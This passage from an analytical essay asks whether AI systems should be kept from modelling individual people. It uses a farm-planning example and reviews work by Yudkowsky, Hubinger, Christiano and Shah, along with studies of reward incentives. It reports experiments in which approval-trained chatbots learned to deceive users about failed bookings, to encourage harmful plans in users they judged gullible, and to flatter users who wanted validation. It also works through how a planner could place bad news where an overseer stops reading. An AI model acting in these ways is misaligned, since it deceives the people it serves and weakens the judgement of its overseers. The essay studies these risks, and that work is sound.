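| Message 2 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| The better message for each type | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

A system that knows only how agronomists respond on average sends message 1 to everyone and succeeds 60 percent of the time, 25 percentage points above the plain report. Knowing which type it is writing to adds another 15 points. In this example, a perfect ban on models of individuals would remove the smaller part of the gain, and the overseer would still sign far more bad schedules than she should.

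Other numbers support the view. Suppose message 1 worked on type A with probability 0.8 and on type B with only 0.1, and message 2 did the reverse. The best single message would succeed 45 percent of the time, and matching the message to the person would succeed 80 percent of the time. Generic knowledge would add 10 percentage points and individual knowledge 35. The view therefore depends on the empirical premise that generic knowledge adds little, and neither Yudkowsky nor Hubinger supplies evidence for it. Experiments that compare personalised messages with generic ones can test it.

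Yudkowsky does not treat generic influence as harmless either. He warned in *User maximization* (2016) that designers who tell an AI to maximise a quantity that includes a user's response have told it to optimise the user. This applies equally to a system that sends everyone message 1 because that message gets the most signatures and to one that picks a message for each reader.

The comparison with perfect knowledge favours individual models, however. Suppose the system has only a clue to the agronomist's type, which is right with probability q whichever type she is. If it follows the clue, it succeeds with probability 0.35 + 0.4q. That beats 0.60 only when q is above 0.625, so if the clue is right six times in ten, the system does better to ignore it and send everyone message 1. A clue that is right nine times in ten raises success to 0.71, compared with 0.75 for perfect knowledge. This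 modestly supports Yudkowsky's cap, since a sufficiently vague model of the reader adds nothing to generic knowledge.

Feedback can sharpen a vague model fairly quickly. On Monday the system sends message 1. If the agronomist refuses to sign, the odds that she is type B go from even to 3 to 1, and the system switches to message 2 on Tuesday. If she signs, it stays with message 1. If her type stays the same and nothing else links the two days, its expected success on Tuesday is 0.64, and this would approach 0.75 over a season. The system needs only a tally of her verdicts and some arithmetic, so a rule against "modelling her mind" might not clearly cover what it does.

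### Recognising every model of a person

Yudkowsky himself raised several objections to the behaviorist genie. The first of his two designs needs a reliable way to tell whenever the AI is trying to model a human, which includes modelling anything that humans partly affect. On a farm, humans affect nearly everything. For example, the moisture in a field can depend on whether a worker forgot to close a valve, so a good enough model of the soil may include a model of that worker.

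The design with human monitors scales poorly. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that tries to open a new subject involving people every second. Somebody would have to check each one, which comes to 28,800 checks in an eight-hour shift.

STEM AI has a similar gap. Hubinger points out that a model limited to the subjects in its sandbox could still create another model that considers subjects outside it. A farm system that has no model of the agronomist might write a small scheduling program that learns from her signatures. Hubinger suggests either preventing the AI from doing any optimisation of its own or making all of that optimisation myopic, so that the AI chooses outputs by a fixed standard and not by their consequences. He hopes that either condition would be easier to enforce without human models, but he leaves open which is right.

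A defender of the view can reply that it requires less of overseers than Yudkowsky's design does. They would have to find out only whether the system treats its readers differently, not find every trace of humanity in the soil model. They could test this by giving the system the same field data with different reader histories. The forgetful worker in the soil model would pass, and rightly, as long as he affects only the irrigation and not what the system tells him.

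This reply is good, but it is weaker on a farm with one overseer, because a system could have fitted its wording to her during training and so would not need to consult any history at run time.

### The loss of usefulness

Yudkowsky calls the genie's restriction very severe. It would close off several obvious ways for an AI to learn what people value, even when the AI only has to understand a command. In a comment on the Arbital entry, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that he would be shocked if people accepted such a massive loss of effectiveness for the sake of safety. To him, this seemed to require both a very well-coordinated group or world and the failure of every reasonable approach to controlling AI. He thought the idea was not worth much attention until more urgent questions ran out.

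Hubinger adds that STEM AI is the only one of his eleven proposals that cannot help with alignment research, because its safety comes from not thinking about humans, and aligning an AI with humans involves thinking about them. STEM AI could produce technology that makes powerful AI easier to build without making that AI any safer.

Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose an AI whose one overriding aim is to empower designated human principals, the people it answers to. To do this, it would have to distinguish those people from everyone else and work out what they are trying to correct. Knowledge of particular people would then be part of what makes the system safe, and a rule against such knowledge would make the system less safe.

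The objection about usefulness has a reasonable answer for narrow systems. Hubinger thinks that AI that works on protein folding or nanotechnology could bring larger economic gains than any other form of advanced AI. A farm system needs very little psychology to water carrots, and it can obey a stop switch without a model of the person who pressed it.

Banning only models of individual people would sacrifice less usefulness than either the behaviorist genie or STEM AI, since designers could still use what is known about readers in general to lay out a clear report. The system would lose the ability to adapt to individual readers, but some of that loss is easy to repair. For example, a colour-blind agronomist can choose a different map in a settings menu, and she knows what the system has on file about her because she entered it. The loss would be much larger for a tutor or a medical assistant,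 and Christiano's prediction that people would refuse to accept it looks right.

### If thinking about people makes the system dangerous

Christiano's deeper objection is that he finds it hard to imagine being able to "kind of solve AI control" and then getting into trouble because the AI starts thinking about people. He calls that "a super scary bug", a sign of something deeply wrong that will probably cause harm one way or another. On this account, a farm system that would manipulate the agronomist if it had a model of her is already a bad system, and withholding the model doesn't fix the underlying problem.

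The best reply uses a distinction from Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing*. An AI is directed in some domain if it wants to do the right thing there. It is limited if it does not think or act in domains where its designers haven't finished aligning it. If a limited AI suddenly receives an internet connection, it does nothing with it, because nobody has approved that domain. Opposing an AI means letting it look for harmful plans and then trying to stop them from succeeding. For example, an AI sealed in a room may be searching for a way out the whole time.

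The behaviorist genie is a limited AI. If it works as intended, it is not looking for ways around the agronomist, so there is no hostile plan to block. Its designers may have got irrigation right without attempting the much harder job of making it trustworthy about people, and that gap need not be a sign of a deep fault. Yudkowsky never offered the restriction as a complete solution. He expected a behaviorist genie to need most of the other safety work anyway, including work on getting an AI to accept correction.

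Whether the reply succeeds depends on what the system gains from the overseer's decisions. If the farm system earns reward for her signatures, it has an incentive to influence her. Yudkowsky's *User manipulation* treats this incentive as the default for any goal that depends on what users do. Training will favour anything that predicts her signatures, including the tally of verdicts and, if the designers delete it, whatever takes its place. The ban on individual models then opposes the system's incentives, and Christiano's objection applies to it in full.

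## The view that training goals and feedback matter more than knowledge

Rewarding the system for the agronomist's signatures would undermine a ban on models of her. This suggests a third view, that designers should look first at what earns the system reward. A system can know a lot about people and remain fairly safe if nothing in its reward depends on what they think. But a system rewarded for approval can end up manipulating people even if it starts out knowing nothing about them. Shah comes closest to this view, although he talks about tasks more than rewards.

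### Physics and sales

In his 2021 conversation with Garrabrant, Shah suggested rating systems from 0 to 10 by how much they model people. He claimed that a system's rating depends mainly on what its designers want it to do, and much less on where its training feedback comes from. A system for physics questions would score low even if people trained it by hand, while one for sales or marketing would score high because its job is to persuade customers. Shah would therefore like developers to favour tasks such as physics and engineering.

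Garrabrant got Shah to weaken the claim a little. Designers can give feedback on results or on the process of reasoning behind them. On the farm, results feedback could be the weight of the harvest, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. For process feedback, the agronomist would review the plan each morning and mark the steps she thought were badly reasoned. Shah agreed that people have no standard for good reasoning independent of themselves, so a system that learns from their marks also learns about them. He guessed that process feedback might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten, a number he said he had made up, but increase it by only about 1 percent in a sales system.

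The farm planner is much more like the physics system. If it gets process feedback and Shah's guess is roughly right, most of its information about humans will come from how people train it, and little from the words in its task language.

Shah's claim is most convincing if "the task" means whatever the reward measures. If training rewards signatures, the farm system is learning to get schedules signed, which is closer to sales than to the task its designers would describe, watering carrots and removing weeds.

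### When her opinion becomes useful

Causal influence diagrams, which came up earlier in the definition of an incentive, can show whether a reward has this effect. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, proposed reading off such a graph what a system may have an incentive to observe and what it may have an incentive to control. The later definitions in *Agent Incentives* (2021), by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, use three kinds of node: decisions, utilities (here, the reward) and everything else. An arrow into a decision means that the system has that information when it decides. For the farm system, the diagram could be:

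- soil and weather → schedule and report
- schedule and report → agronomist's opinion → signature → reward
- agronomist's habits → agronomist's opinion

The decision is the schedule and report together. Everitt and colleagues use the term "instrumental control incentive" for an incentive to influence the reward through some variable, such as her opinion. The diagram shows only that such an incentive is possible. Whether it exists depends on the numbers attached to the diagram. If she signed everything, for example, her opinion would make no difference to the reward, so there would be no such incentive to influence it.

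The system would also earn more if her habits were sloppier, but no arrow leads from the report to her habits, so the diagram allows no control incentive on them. There would have been one under an earlier definition, which *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) criticises for including events that a system cannot feasibly bring about. On a real farm the arrow might appear over time, since she could stop reading the last pages after a month of accurate reports.

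The diagram also shows when the system would benefit from knowing about her. An observation is "material" if removing it would lower the best reward the system could achieve. A variable has value of information if it would be material once the system could observe it. Her habits have value of information here because, with the two types of agronomist in the previous section, knowing her type raises the chance of a signature on a bad schedule from 0.60 to 0.75, a gain of 0.15 signatures per schedule. The reward that gives the system a reason to influence her therefore also gives it a reason to find out about her.

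Now suppose that a crop simulator scores each schedule before anyone reads the report, and training uses only that score. The agronomist still has to sign before the valves open, but her signature does not affect the reward. Knowing her habits no longer helps the system score higher, and neither does changing her opinion. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) has a small diagram of the same kind of case, in which the system has no incentive to control a variable that does not influence the reward. On the third view, even a detailed file on the agronomist would then do little harm.

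However, the simulator gives no reward for a clear report, so the designers have to set the report's format. It will also miss things that she would notice, such as a hedge in the path of the weeding machine. If the designers adjust the simulator every time she complains, her opinion affects the reward again in the next version.

### Learning without a model

Suppose the designers keep the signature reward, and the system starts with no information about people. It varies its reports at random, and 1 in 100 puts the bad news on the last page. The agronomist signs 70 percent of the schedules that come with those reports and 50 percent of the others. If each round of training makes a type of report more common in proportion to the signatures it gets, the odds of a last-page report are multiplied by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 each round. They start at 1 to 99 and pass even odds after 14 rounds. After 28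 rounds, more than 99 percent of reports put the bad news last.

The system still has no model of a reader who loses concentration by page eight, but it has a learned behavior that works, which is enough for manipulation as defined earlier.

Training can reinforce the trick only if the system sometimes produces it by accident. If the system can only fill in a form where the designers have fixed the position of every item, training cannot teach it to move the bad news.

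### Chatbots that train on approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what this kind of reward does to a chatbot. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users who talked to it and rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers then trained the model on the highest-scoring sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the lowest-scoring sixteenth as bad ones, and repeated the process with the new model.

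There were four settings: users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, asked for a booking through a tool that always failed, asked whether to try something risky, or asked a political question. When every user gave high ratings to bad behaviour, the model learned that behaviour within a few rounds. In the booking setting, for instance, it claimed that failed bookings had gone through or tried to talk users out of their trip.

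Most real users would not reward a therapist for encouraging them to drink, so the researchers then made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning harmful encouragement could win their approval. The model saw a short profile of each user, which for gameable users included hints that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful plans while giving the rest proper advice.

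In one variant, gameable users differed from other users only in their favourite colour. The model learned that people who liked red, unlike those who liked blue, would reward harmful encouragement, and it learned this faster than it had with the profiles about gullibility. In another variant, the model started with identical information about every user, so it had to work out during the conversation whether the user was gameable. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with gameable users and 20 percent of conversations with other users.

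The colour result is good evidence for the third view because the reward produced the link between red and gullibility. General knowledge of people doesn't include that link, so a designer who searched the original model for dangerous information about people who like red would have found none.

Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. They mixed in standard safety data, up to 75 percent of the training set, which reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly but improved scores on safety tests. They also used a second model to filter out harmful conversations before training. This helped in some settings, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and learned to steer users away from making them, which the filter often missed. Both remedies kept user ratings as the goal, so a defender of the third view would expect them to have limited success.

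The experiments had no real users, and some details were artificial, such as a booking tool that never works. The researchers also tried training over as many as ten exchanges, but it was unstable and produced no significant increase in harm over one or two. A bigger limitation for the farm is that Llama had learned from a vast amount of human writing before the experiment. The link between red and approval was new to it, but it could already encourage a gambler. The results show how reward can direct existing knowledge of people, but not how far a system with almost no such knowledge would get.

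### Hidden and stated wishes

A later experiment better isolates the effect of the reward. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one language model to give emotional support, with the simulated user's emotional reaction as the reward. Some of the simulated users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The researchers varied the share of these users from 0 to 50 percent and kept the starting model and training method the same. They then tested each copy on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was at fault.

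Without validation-seeking users in training, the model told at-fault posters that they were in the right about as often as before, roughly a third of the time. That figure rose by 3 to 4 points for every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of these users. The model still distinguished at-fault posters from others about as well as before, but it became more likely to side with both. Asking the model to tell them if they were wrong gave posters no measurable protection. The figure rose by 11 points for at-fault posters who asked and by 13 points for those who did not.

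The effect remained when the researchers replaced the emotional reaction with another model's rating of the whole conversation, which did not directly account for the user's private wish. The ratings probably still reflected users' preferences, because the model had access to their reactions. Designers who replace the agronomist's signature with an automatic judge could have the same problem if the judge has access to her replies.

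In these runs, the model had no information about what each user wanted. When the researchers supplied it during training, the model endorsed validation-seekers at least 96 percent of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and endorsed other at-fault posters less often than before. Information about individuals therefore changed whom the model flattered, but the model flattered people even when it lacked that information. This is evidence against the idea that banning models of individuals would be enough, at least for a system that trains on approval.

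Zhang and colleagues could not settle whether a meaningless tag would have the same effect as a stated wish. One run with an arbitrary tag produced no targeting, unlike the favourite-colour experiment, but training in that run went unusually. They also used only one main model family and one family of simulated users. They connect their result with *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), which analyses mathematically how training on human preferences makes a model endorse users' false beliefs and traces this drift to a gap in average reward.

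Developers do train on the reactions of real users. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes RLUF, a 2025 method that trains a reward model to predict positive reactions in a live product. Its developers reported a gain with real users. They also reported pressure towards gaming the reward, which they had to balance against helpfulness and safety.

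### Ten thousand verdicts

Each accept-or-reject decision can give a system at most 1 bit of information about its overseer. If the agronomist accepts or rejects 50 valve openings separately every morning, she makes 10,000 decisions in a 200-day season, so the system could learn up to 10,000 bits about her from this feedback, whatever words the task language contains.

| What the system receives | Most it can carry | What the bits are about |
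|---|---|---|
| Table of weeds: 200 species in five fields | 1,000 bits, once | What the growers want |
| Harvest weight, recorded as one of 1,024 values | 10 bits per season | The crop |
| One signature a day for 200 days | 200 bits | The schedules and her judgement of them |
| A grade from 1 to 5 on each of 20 planning steps a day, for 200 days | About 9,300 bits | Her judgement of each step |
| 50 accept-or-reject decisions a day for 200 days | 10,000 bits | Her judgement of each valve opening |

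The fourth row is process feedback. Each grade carries up to log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, so 20 grades carry up to about 46 bits a morning, compared with 1 bit for a signature. This illustrates Shah's concession to Garrabrant. Designers could remove 950 bits by cutting the table of weeds to ten species, but that would not limit what the grades reveal about the agronomist.

The real amounts would be lower than these upper limits. Suppose she accepts half of all valve openings, and their quality predicts her verdict nine times in ten. About 0.47 bits per verdict then remain unexplained, or 4,700 bits over the season, and that total includes the effects of her moods and chance as well as her habits. Many verdicts also repeat the same information, such as the 3 bits that identify the page she always skips.

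But the system may get those 3 bits from very little feedback. Suppose it puts the bad news on a different page each morning, and the agronomist refuses to sign whenever she sees it. After at most seven mornings, the system has enough information to identify which of the eight pages she skips.

It also matters whether the verdicts come from one known person. Williams and colleagues point out that paid annotators are harder to game than users in one respect. A model usually has no information about which annotator will judge it, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators on average. If a company sold the planner to 50 farms, it could pool their verdicts and remove the names. That would make it much harder for the system to learn which page any one agronomist skips, though it could still learn that most people stop reading before page eight.

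### A goal without means, and means without a goal

An incentive can have no effect if the system has no way to act on it. In another of Williams and colleagues' variants, the user's first message contained very little evidence of whether the user was gameable. The model struggled to treat gameable and non-gameable users differently from that message alone, but had no trouble after a second exchange. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, a user's opening message was also a poor indicator of what that user wanted. Withholding information protected people from being singled out, but the model changed its behaviour towards everyone.

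A system with the right goal can still have reasons to control what an overseer sees. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) proved that an assistant that shares the human's goals exactly may still do best to hide information, for example when the human makes more mistakes with complete information than with less. A farm system whose goal really was a good harvest might cut the report from eight pages to two because the agronomist misreads long ones.

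Emmons and colleagues call this interference rather than deception, because a person who knows how the assistant behaves can still form accurate, though less certain, beliefs. If the agronomist knows about the shorter reports and approves, the system is not manipulating her. But making that choice well requires information about how she misreads reports, so a human model would still be useful to the system even with a perfect reward.

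Knowledge without a goal is a more serious problem for the third view. Garrabrant told Shah that he found the word "incentive" distracting because he cared about whether the system modelled people at all. Someone can always add the incentive later, deliberately or through a bug.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, showed how easily this can happen. They had 15 language models play customer-service assistants and give advice on choices between two options. In one scenario, a customer who is short of money asks an airline's assistant whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. The researchers first recorded which option each model recommended without a goal, then added a sentence to its hidden instructions telling it to get the customer to choose the other option.

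The nine open-source models pushed the second option in 13.9 percent of replies without that sentence and in 54.1 percent with it. The goal also made the models more likely to use a customer's finances as a reason to accept, and this increase was 10.4 percentage points larger when the customer mentioned money problems than when the customer said money was no issue. One assistant, for example, cited a customer's tight finances as a reason to take the smaller sum. The researchers measured only what the models wrote, not whether real customers would have followed the advice.

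The models had the same knowledge of people with and without the extra sentence, so the goal made a large difference, as the third view predicts. Relying on a harmless goal is therefore risky, because whoever writes the instructions can quickly change it. But a goal set by instruction does not always succeed. GPT-6.1-sol, an OpenAI model, pushed the hidden option in at most 2.1 percent of replies under every set of instructions. Jiang and colleagues conclude that safeguards inside a model are possible, but their experiment does not show which part of GPT-6.1-sol's training made the difference.

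The farm's owner could also tell the planner to win the agronomist over. With only its table of weeds and a fixed form, the planner could do very little to persuade her, at least until someone trained it on her answers.

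## What a vocabulary reveals about the people who made it

A planner with only a table of weeds would be poor at persuasion because the table contains so little information about people. Whether that is true of task languages in general depends on what "vocabulary" means. It can mean a list of terms with formal definitions, like the table. It can mean terms that a system has learned from labelled examples, such as photographs that agronomists have sorted into weeds and crops. It can also mean word meanings that a program has extracted from a huge body of text. The word "weed" could appear in all three, but they would contain very different amounts of information about human psychology.

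### The bare list

Suppose the designers sort 200 plant species into crop, weed or neither, once for the whole farm. Each entry has three possible values, so it carries at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits, and the whole list carries at most 200 × log₂ 3 ≈ 317 bits, which fits into 40 bytes. (The earlier table held up to 1,000 bits because it covered five fields separately.) The real amount is lower. Someone who already knows that the list has 10 crops and 60 weeds can learn at most 228 bits from it, and could predict many of those from a textbook on vegetable growing.

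The list is safe because the designers filled it in by asking what the farm grows and what gets in the way, and the agronomist's reading habits had no effect on the answers. The entries therefore share no information with her habits, unless something else influenced both. The list's small size would not be enough to make it safe, since it takes only 3 bits to identify the page she skips.

That could happen if she filled in the list herself. Suppose she works through the Latin names alphabetically and marks the last twenty, from *Urtica* (nettles) to *Zea* (maize), as "neither". Nettles are weeds on this farm and maize is a crop, so she has probably stopped paying attention. Knowing this would help somebody hide bad news from her in a long report. Designers can mostly prevent such leaks by having someone other than the overseer fill in the list and a second person check it. How much a stronger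 reasoner could infer from such a clue remains open.

In a bare list, the choice of words doesn't affect what the machine does. Designers could replace "weed" with "class 2" throughout, and the machine would pull up the same plants. This swap is an easy test. If the schedule or the report changes afterward, the system is getting some of the word's meaning from somewhere other than the list.

### What colour words record

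The farm's list records the interests of a few growers. Colour words make it easier to study whether vocabularies in general record what their users need, because researchers can show the same colours to speakers of many languages.

Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, treat a colour vocabulary as a way of compressing what speakers want to say. They used the World Color Survey, in which speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies named 330 colour chips, and added similar data for English. Their method has four steps:

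1. Place each chip in a three-dimensional space where the distance between nearby colours tracks how different they look to people. A speaker thinking of a chip has a slightly fuzzy colour in mind, which the model represents as a bell-shaped cloud around the chip.
2. Estimate how often speakers need to talk about each chip.
3. For each language, calculate two amounts of mutual information. Complexity, I(M;W), is how much a speaker's word W depends on the meaning M she has in mind. Accuracy, I(W;U), is how much the word tells a listener about the colour U.
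4. Calculate the best possible vocabularies, which minimise I(M;W) − β·I(W;U), and see how close the real ones come. The number β sets how much accuracy is worth relative to complexity.

A language with a single colour word would have zero complexity, and a listener would learn nothing from hearing the word. With a separate word for each chip, complexity could reach log₂ 330, or about 8.4 bits. Real languages fall in between, and all of them came close to the theoretical limit, with β averaging about 1.03. To check that the limit wasn't too easy to approach, Zaslavsky and colleagues made 39 variants of each vocabulary by shifting its categories around the colour circle. For 93 percent of the languages, the real vocabulary was closer to the limit than every variant. The theory wrongly predicts that yellow is the first colour category to emerge, whereas the simplest vocabularies in the survey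 have black, white and red without a dominant yellow.

The same approach seems to work for words closer to farming. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) applies it to names for animals and human-made objects and finds that a series of efficient vocabularies reproduces parts of the order in which languages are thought to gain animal terms.

But efficiency alone reveals little about human minds. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to play a colour-discrimination game, and the networks developed vocabularies that balanced accuracy and complexity much as human languages do. They conclude that this efficiency is a general property of communication with discrete symbols and doesn't depend on human biology. In *Cultural evolution via iterated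 learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023) also got efficient, human-like colour words from neural networks by combining communication with repeated learning.

Zaslavsky and colleagues also assumed that speakers of every language have the same needs, which they estimated from the naming data, so their result can't show what any particular community needs to talk about. *What we talk about when we talk about colors* (Twomey, Roberts and colleagues, 2021) infers each community's needs from its vocabulary, across 130 languages.

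They began with the colour that speakers of each language had picked as the best example of each term, such as the reddest red. They assumed that this colour is the average of all the colours the term covers, weighted by how often each comes up. As a simplified example, suppose speakers use a term for two shades, at positions 4 and 8 on a scale from yellow to red. If both came up equally often, the average would be 6. If speakers place the best example at 7, the redder shade must come up three times as often as the other.

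With 330 chips, many patterns of need would fit the best examples, so the algorithm Twomey and colleagues used picks the most even one. They then used the inferred needs to predict which term speakers would apply to each chip, and checked the predictions against results from a naming experiment that they had not used to infer the needs.

Averaged over all the languages, speakers needed to refer to some colours, such as bright reds and yellows, up to 36 times as much as others, such as blue-green pastels and browns. The inferred needs gave better predictions than assuming equal needs in 84 percent of the 110 languages tested. Needs also varied between languages, mostly in ways that Twomey and colleagues could not explain. They were 8.4 percent more similar when two communities lived in the same type of ecological region, but belonging to the same language family made no significant difference.

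This is fairly strong evidence that a vocabulary records what its users need to talk about. If a farm's task language had eleven terms for stages of tomato ripeness and one for all grasses, anyone could guess that the farm sells tomatoes. But besides a list of words, Twomey and colleagues needed speakers' choices of the best examples and the positions of the colours, which they took from an existing model of human vision. A system with only the words "red", "yellow" and "green" would have neither.

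The inferred needs reveal a little psychology. They correlate weakly with the colours of objects that people pick out as the foreground of a photograph (a rank correlation of 0.3 across chips of medium lightness). They are also high for the colours of ripe fruit eaten by primates with colour vision like ours. A system that had these needs might therefore guess that people notice red more than pale blue-green, which is a reason not to let it choose the colours in its own report. The guess would be about attention in general, and people who design warning signs already know it.

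### Labelled photographs

Designers are more likely to teach a weeding machine the concept "weed" from photographs than from a botanical definition, because the machine has to recognize weeds in camera images. The result is an image classifier, a program that has learned which pictures people call weeds and which they call crops. Under this report's definition, the classifier is already a crude human model, because it predicts the label a person would give.

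Two experiments show that classifiers of this kind hold some information about human vision. Both use adversarial images, which are pictures altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. A program makes one by repeatedly adjusting the pixels to raise the classifier's confidence in a chosen wrong answer, while keeping every change below a set limit.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether such changes also affect people. They computed the changes against ten classifiers to avoid exploiting the quirks of any one. They added a layer to the front of each classifier that blurs an image roughly as the eye does. Their 38 viewers saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds and chose between two answers, such as cat and dog. Of 35 viewers who sorted cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on altered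 pictures than on the originals.

Any added noise might have that effect, so the researchers also added the same changes flipped upside down. The flipped changes contained the same amount of noise but barely affected the classifiers. Of the 35 viewers, 22 did worse with the upright changes than with the flipped ones. In a further test, viewers had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" or "dog" for an aeroplane altered towards "dog". They chose the answer the change was meant to produce significantly more than half the time. Without a time limit, the pictures generally did not fool people.

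*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports effect sizes for this brief-viewing design and for four experiments in which people could look for as long as they liked. On the 0 to 255 scale of pixel brightness, the changes were up to 32 levels in the first experiment, 2 to 16 in the next three and 16 in the last.

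| What viewers did | Viewers | Effect (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Classified a briefly shown picture | 38 | 4 to 9 percentage points more errors than with flipped changes |
| Chose the more cat-like of two versions of a cat picture, one altered towards "cat" and one away from it | 389 | 3 to 5 points above chance |
| Chose the more cat-like of two versions of a different picture, one altered towards "cat" and one with the same change mirrored | 396 | 5 to 7 points above chance |
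| Chose between a version altered towards "cat" and one altered towards, for example, "truck" | 389 | 5 to 7 points above chance |
| Chose between versions made with two types of neural network | 396 | 10 to 13 points above chance in favour of one type |

The third experiment with unlimited viewing also shows that the effect is much weaker in people. With changes of only 2 levels, people chose the intended picture 52 percent of the time, compared with 85.3 percent for a neural network that was not used to make the changes. Even with changes of 16 levels, people made few mistakes when they only had to say what a single picture showed.

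*Humans can decipher adversarial images* reported that people can reliably anticipate how machines will label such pictures, but *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement fell to near chance once the experimenters controlled for details such as which images and answers they offered. Veerabadran and colleagues point out that many of the pictures in the first study had obvious alterations, so viewers could make an educated guess. Their own experiments avoid that problem, so a small effect on perception is likely.

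### Whether the labels or the images carry it

For a task language, it matters whether this information about human vision comes from the labels or from the photographs. If it comes from the labels, people's words contain information about how they see. Veerabadran and colleagues attribute it to the photographs. They argue that people and networks are sensitive to the same subtle statistical patterns in natural images, and they note that two very different types of network both predicted human choices.

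Their experiments can't settle the matter, because every condition they describe used classifiers trained with human labels. A better test would train one network on labelled photographs and another on the same photographs without labels, then compare how well each network's alterations work on people. The type of network matters too. The two types in the last experiment had learned from the same data and were almost equally accurate, but the one whose alterations worked better on people relied more on shapes, as people do.

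By a rough count, the photographs carry far more information than the labels. A label that picks one of 1,000 categories carries at most 10 bits, whereas an uncompressed colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels has about 1.6 million. Most of those bits have nothing to do with human vision, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, a network probably learns from the labels only which visual pattern goes with the word "cat", not how people see. The photographs also reflect choices that people made. Elsayed and colleagues, for example, had to remove pet pictures with large green lawns because nearly all of them showed dogs.

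On the farm, the labels could also carry the labellers' mistakes, which would be worse than carrying information about vision. Suppose tired workers mark 3,000 photographs as weed or not weed and get 5 percent wrong. Even if we knew what each plant was, the labels could still hold up to 860 bits about where the workers went wrong. If the workers tend to mistake young beets for weeds, the classifier will learn to do the same, and the system will then contain a small model of a human error.

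Designers can remove most of this by letting each photographed seedling grow until it is unmistakable, then labelling the early pictures. The classifier would then predict what the plant is instead of what a tired worker would call it. But it would still have learned from the photographs, so it might be usable for altering pictures.

A farm system that puts photographs in its report could in principle retouch a picture of a dry row to make it look slightly healthier. Even if its designers let it edit pixels, the experiments suggest a small gain at best. They measured choices between nearly identical pictures, not decisions about watering a field, and Veerabadran and colleagues leave open whether such changes could make something look more trustworthy. Sending the original camera files straight to the agronomist would prevent the retouching.

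### Words learned from text

A program can learn the meaning of "weed" by reading, without a definition or photograph. It gives each word a vector, which is a list of several hundred numbers or more, and adjusts the numbers until words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. Storing 300 numbers of 32 bits for each of the farm's 200 plant names would take 1.92 million bits, compared with 317 for the bare list. Most of those bits aren't about human minds, but 317 bits is no longer the limit on what the vocabulary could reveal about the people who made it.

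Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan showed in 2017 that such vectors contain human attitudes. They adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists measure how readily people link one group of things with pleasant or unpleasant words. Their version needs no human subjects. *Effect of dimensionality change on the bias of word embeddings* (2023) explains it with flowers and insects, and *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) sets out the formal steps. For each word w, the test calculates

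s(w) = average similarity to pleasant words − average similarity to unpleasant words

Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose "rose" has an average similarity of 0.5 to the pleasant words and 0.2 to the unpleasant ones. Its score is the difference, 0.3. If "wasp" has 0.1 and 0.4, it scores −0.3. The test compares the scores of all the flowers with those of all the insects, then shuffles the words between the two groups many times to estimate how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large.

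According to *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018), Caliskan and colleagues found that vectors trained on large public collections of text consistently reproduce the biases that the human test measures. *Attesting Biases and Discrimination using Language Semantics* (2019) adds that their vectors came from a corpus of 840 billion words, and that they also compared official labour statistics with how close female-sounding names were to various occupations. *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings* (2019) quotes them as saying that text contains "recoverable and accurate imprints of our historic biases".

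Caliskan and colleagues chose which associations to look for, but a program can also find associations that no one specified in advance. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) describes a method that generates its own tests from a set of vectors and a list of names. The researchers asked members of the public about the results from three sets of vectors and found that the associations largely matched human stereotypes about race, gender, religion and age.

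It is less clear what kind of attitude the vectors record. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* argues that the test mixes attitudes people hold openly with ones they may not notice in themselves. The mixture hardly matters for manipulation, because a system that has these vectors can still check whether "treated" sits closer to the pleasant words than "sprayed" does, and use the nicer word in its report. This amounts to a simple population model of how words make people feel. The vectors can't show whether the nicer word would change the agronomist's decision.

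Text also records how people describe each other. In *Deep Lexical Hypothesis*, a draft that had not been peer reviewed, Cutler and Condon (2022) asked whether a language model contains the structure that psychologists find in personality surveys. Psychologists usually ask people to rate themselves or others on several hundred adjectives, such as "talkative" or "rude". They then look for adjectives whose ratings rise and fall together and summarise them in a few broad factors. The "Big Five" personality traits came from this kind of work.

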